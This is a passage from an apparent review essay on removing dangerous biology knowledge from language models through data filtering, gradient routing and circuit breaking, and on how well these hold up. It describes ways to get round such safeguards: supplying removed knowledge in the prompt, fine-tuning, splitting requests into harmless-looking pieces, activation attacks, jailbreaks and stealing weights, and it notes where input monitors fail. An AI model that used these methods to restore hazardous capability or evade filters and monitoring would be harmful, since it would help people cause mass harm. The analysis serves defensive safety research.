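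$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Their other example is more worrying. A developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, and a user describes a substance with a bomb's properties under another name. A model that still knows enough chemistry may be able to derive a recipe.

A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because even a model that never saw the forbidden data can use a definition supplied in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter prompts and answers, though they expect the filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. If developers instead train the model to refuse a subject, an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and a refusal can reveal which recipes are worth pursuing.

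The paper has no experiments, and its examples suit its argument unusually well. A tiger can be defined briefly using concepts the model already knows. But a lot of dangerous biology consists of measurements, such as which mutation had which effect, that can't be derived from definitions. A user would have to find them before pasting them into the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biothreat information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology forget set. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Models with circuit breaking did not, even though the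 abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any biothreat text, including text in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protects against both closed-book and open-book prompting, but no model in the study resisted open-book prompting combined with fine-tuning.

These questions test reading comprehension, and a person who already had the abstract would hardly need the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect the model to add little when it has search tools, since a person can use those directly. That seems right for single facts, but less convincing for tasks that require combining dozens of papers, where a model that can read them all quickly could be a real help. Their test used one abstract at a time, but the papers in the forget set average about 6,200 tokens, judging by the size of their fine-tuning attack, so a model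 that accepts a million tokens could take in about 160 of them at once.

Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to in-context attacks as filtering is, though they did not test this. They present localization as one layer of protection among several.

Prompts can also help recover knowledge without containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues showed their models 16 other questions with correct answers before each test question. The filtered models resisted this better than the unfiltered model but worse than the models with circuit breaking.

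### Working out what is missing

A capable model might not need the documents at all. In a small example from the NULLs experiments on Wikipedia, a model correctly inferred facts without reading the article that states them. That model had one billion parameters, and a stronger reasoner with more background knowledge should be able to fill larger gaps.

In a comment on the forum version of Roland and colleagues' post on GRAM, a reader asked whether the method would stay useful once models can learn continually and rederive whatever they lack. The respondent pointed out that the question applies equally to data filtering and argued that both would still be useful. The respondent addressed only the in-context case, in which someone gives a model huge amounts of virology text and it derives instructions for a weapon. In that case, the respondent argued, the developer of a closed model could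 monitor users' prompts and intervene before the model answers. Even if the attack works, it uses more compute than asking a model that already knows the subject, because the model first has to process millions of tokens.

This is a reasonable defence of removal as an obstacle, but it leaves the harder part of the question open. Monitoring inputs works only if they look suspicious. A model that can reason from ordinary biochemistry to a dangerous result needs no virology papers in its prompt, so a monitor would have to catch the problem in the reasoning or the answer. The extra compute also becomes a weaker deterrent as running models gets cheaper. With continual learning, a model could relearn the subject from what it reads during use, unless the developer routes those weight updates too.

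Nobody has measured how much deleted knowledge a model can rederive as it gets larger. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects than smaller ones. Some of that ability presumably comes from general knowledge and reasoning, which deletion is meant to preserve.

### Published, hosted and stolen weights

If a developer deletes a model's virology module before publishing the model, nobody who downloads it can switch the module back on or reach it with a prompt. Users can still try prompting, rederivation and relearning, though relearning was about as slow in the experiments as for a filtered model. The developer can't see what users type or recall the copies. Circuit breaking adds little protection because a downloader can fine-tune it away. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on deletion, which doesn't stop someone who has the right papers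 from pasting them into the prompt.

A company that hosts the model on its own servers is in a much better position. Users send text but don't have access to the weights, so relearning is a threat only if the company also lets customers fine-tune. The company can leave the virology module off for the general public, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) can't use a module that isn't running. It can also check prompts for pasted papers and keep circuit breaking in place. The weak point is then control over who gets which version, because someone who takes over a vetted laboratory's account gets its virology model.

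In-context learning can even be useful to such a company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest serving everyone a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of dual-use documents that the model can read when needed. This requires no modules or special training. It probably works less well than a model that learned the subject in pretraining, though they did not test this. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* proposes another use for a module, which is to turn it down in stages and watch how the outputs change, to find out when a model is drawing on dangerous knowledge.

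Deletion doesn't protect against theft of the complete weights, because they still include the core and all the modules. The thief only has to switch the modules on. The same applies to SGTM if the company keeps a copy from before the deletion, as Shilov and colleagues suggest doing for trusted users. Filtering doesn't help either if the thief takes the version trained on virology.

As a partial defence, a developer can store the modules separately from the core, on better guarded machines. At two bytes per parameter, each module of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model takes up roughly 100 megabytes, a size that makes it easier to steal as well as to guard. If the developer had already published the core, a thief with the virology module could restore that capability to any downloaded copy. Publishing the core is therefore much riskier if the developer keeps using the modules internally.

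### Entanglement

Entanglement is the overlap between knowledge that a developer wants to remove and knowledge it wants to keep. Roland and colleagues warn that where the overlap is large, no method may be able to separate the two cleanly. In their post, they ask whether this could make even data filtering ineffective, because each improvement in forgetting would remove too much useful biology knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of GRAM for general readers, calls entanglement "a deeper open problem" for both filtering and routing.

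Part of the difficulty comes from filtering whole documents. If a long medical review contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either remove the whole review or keep the paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. This reduced the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to the abilities worth keeping. The effect grew with training compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less compute-efficient. These results suggest that some of the apparent entanglement between wanted and unwanted abilities came from labelling whole documents.

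But a finer filter can't separate knowledge that both uses share. How a virus gets into a cell matters to someone designing a vaccine and to someone designing a weapon. Removing that explanation from the training data hurts both, while keeping it leaves a model some of what it would need to rederive the filtered knowledge, as in the zebra problem but with much higher stakes.

Current tests probably understate how much useful knowledge is lost. To check that filtering had spared ordinary biology, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. They left out its questions on virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with WMDP. This makes sense, because a model that forgets dangerous virology will do worse on a virology exam. But it also means the test barely measures the loss in the subjects where a vaccine researcher would notice it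 most.

### What loss and test scores leave out

Most of the evidence on localization comes from loss averaged over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a 1,000-token passage from a laboratory protocol has ten tokens that matter, such as a temperature, a concentration and the name of an enzyme. If removal raises the loss on each of those ten by 3 nats, the model gives each of them about a twentieth of its former probability, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 10 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.03 nats. If the model only became worse at the style of scientific papers, higher loss on the other 990 tokens could raise the average by ten times as much.

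So a model may still be able to do a dangerous task after its loss on virology papers rises, and it may have lost important details even if the rise is small. Roland and colleagues argue that loss strongly predicts performance on other tasks, but accept that it may not capture everything. The table shows what researchers measured after removing the knowledge.

| Work | Measure of what the model still knew | Questions on dangerous subjects? |
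|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Perplexity | No |
| ERA, on language models | Loss | No |
| SGTM | Loss | No |
| GRAM | Loss, converted to compute ratios | No |
| NULLs | Loss, and questions on Wikipedia articles and Harry Potter | No |
| UNDO | Loss on Korean, accuracy on arithmetic, WMDP for Gemma | Yes, for Gemma |
| REX | WMDP accuracy | Yes |
| Filtering, by O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP accuracy and the open-book test | Yes |

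All the experiments that localized knowledge during pretraining are in the rows marked "No". SGTM's models were too small for WMDP, but GRAM's largest model has 5 billion parameters, not far short of the 6.9 billion in the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested on WMDP. However, GRAM's model trained on only about 100 billion tokens, while the filtered models trained on 550 billion. A useful next step would be to test a model of GRAM's size on WMDP with the virology module on and off.

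Scores on questions also have problems. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP measures factual knowledge related to biological risk. Causing real harm may take other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools over many steps. The scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

Hoping to strengthen filtering, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget papers with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false papers were meant to teach the models wrong answers, but they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the text sounded enough like biology to help the models guess from the multiple-choice options. They suggest a similar explanation for an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the network's activations until the model answers 32 practice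 questions correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model never saw the options side by side.

A model's test score can make it look more or less dangerous than it is. A filtered model that regains a few points after an attack may have learned nothing dangerous, and a model that scores at chance on multiple-choice questions may still help someone with a practical task. None of the studies in the table had people try a dangerous or closely related task with and without the model's help.

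### Assistant training, larger models and production

After pretraining, developers usually apply instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Roland and colleagues did not apply either to their GRAM models, and say that such training could strengthen or erode the separation between the core and the modules.

The developer has to decide which modules are on during this training, and the separation could erode either way. If the virology module is off while the model practises answering questions about viruses, the core has to learn the answers. If the module is on, the core may come to depend on it, as it did when Roland and colleagues always switched a module on during general training. Leaving out every question about viruses would avoid both problems, but the virology version might then be a poor assistant for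 the laboratory that needs it.

Filtered models have a similar gap, because O'Brien and colleagues also skipped instruction tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* discusses a related worry, that a model may need to know about a subject to refuse requests about it. A model that knows no virology might not recognize a dangerous question, which matters mostly when the user has pasted in papers that would help it answer. Circuit breaking works on filtered models, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that developers can still train a safeguard into a model that lacks the knowledge.

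It is also unclear whether these results would hold for larger models and more realistic training setups. Roland and colleagues have not verified that their trends continue beyond 5 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues note that biology made up about 4% of their training tokens, probably a larger share than a dangerous subject would in practice, and that they used simple transformers instead of the mixture-of-experts designs common in modern models.

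As of July 2026, GRAM was not in any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic wrote that "we're not sure it ever will be". Data filtering is further along. By August 2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result.
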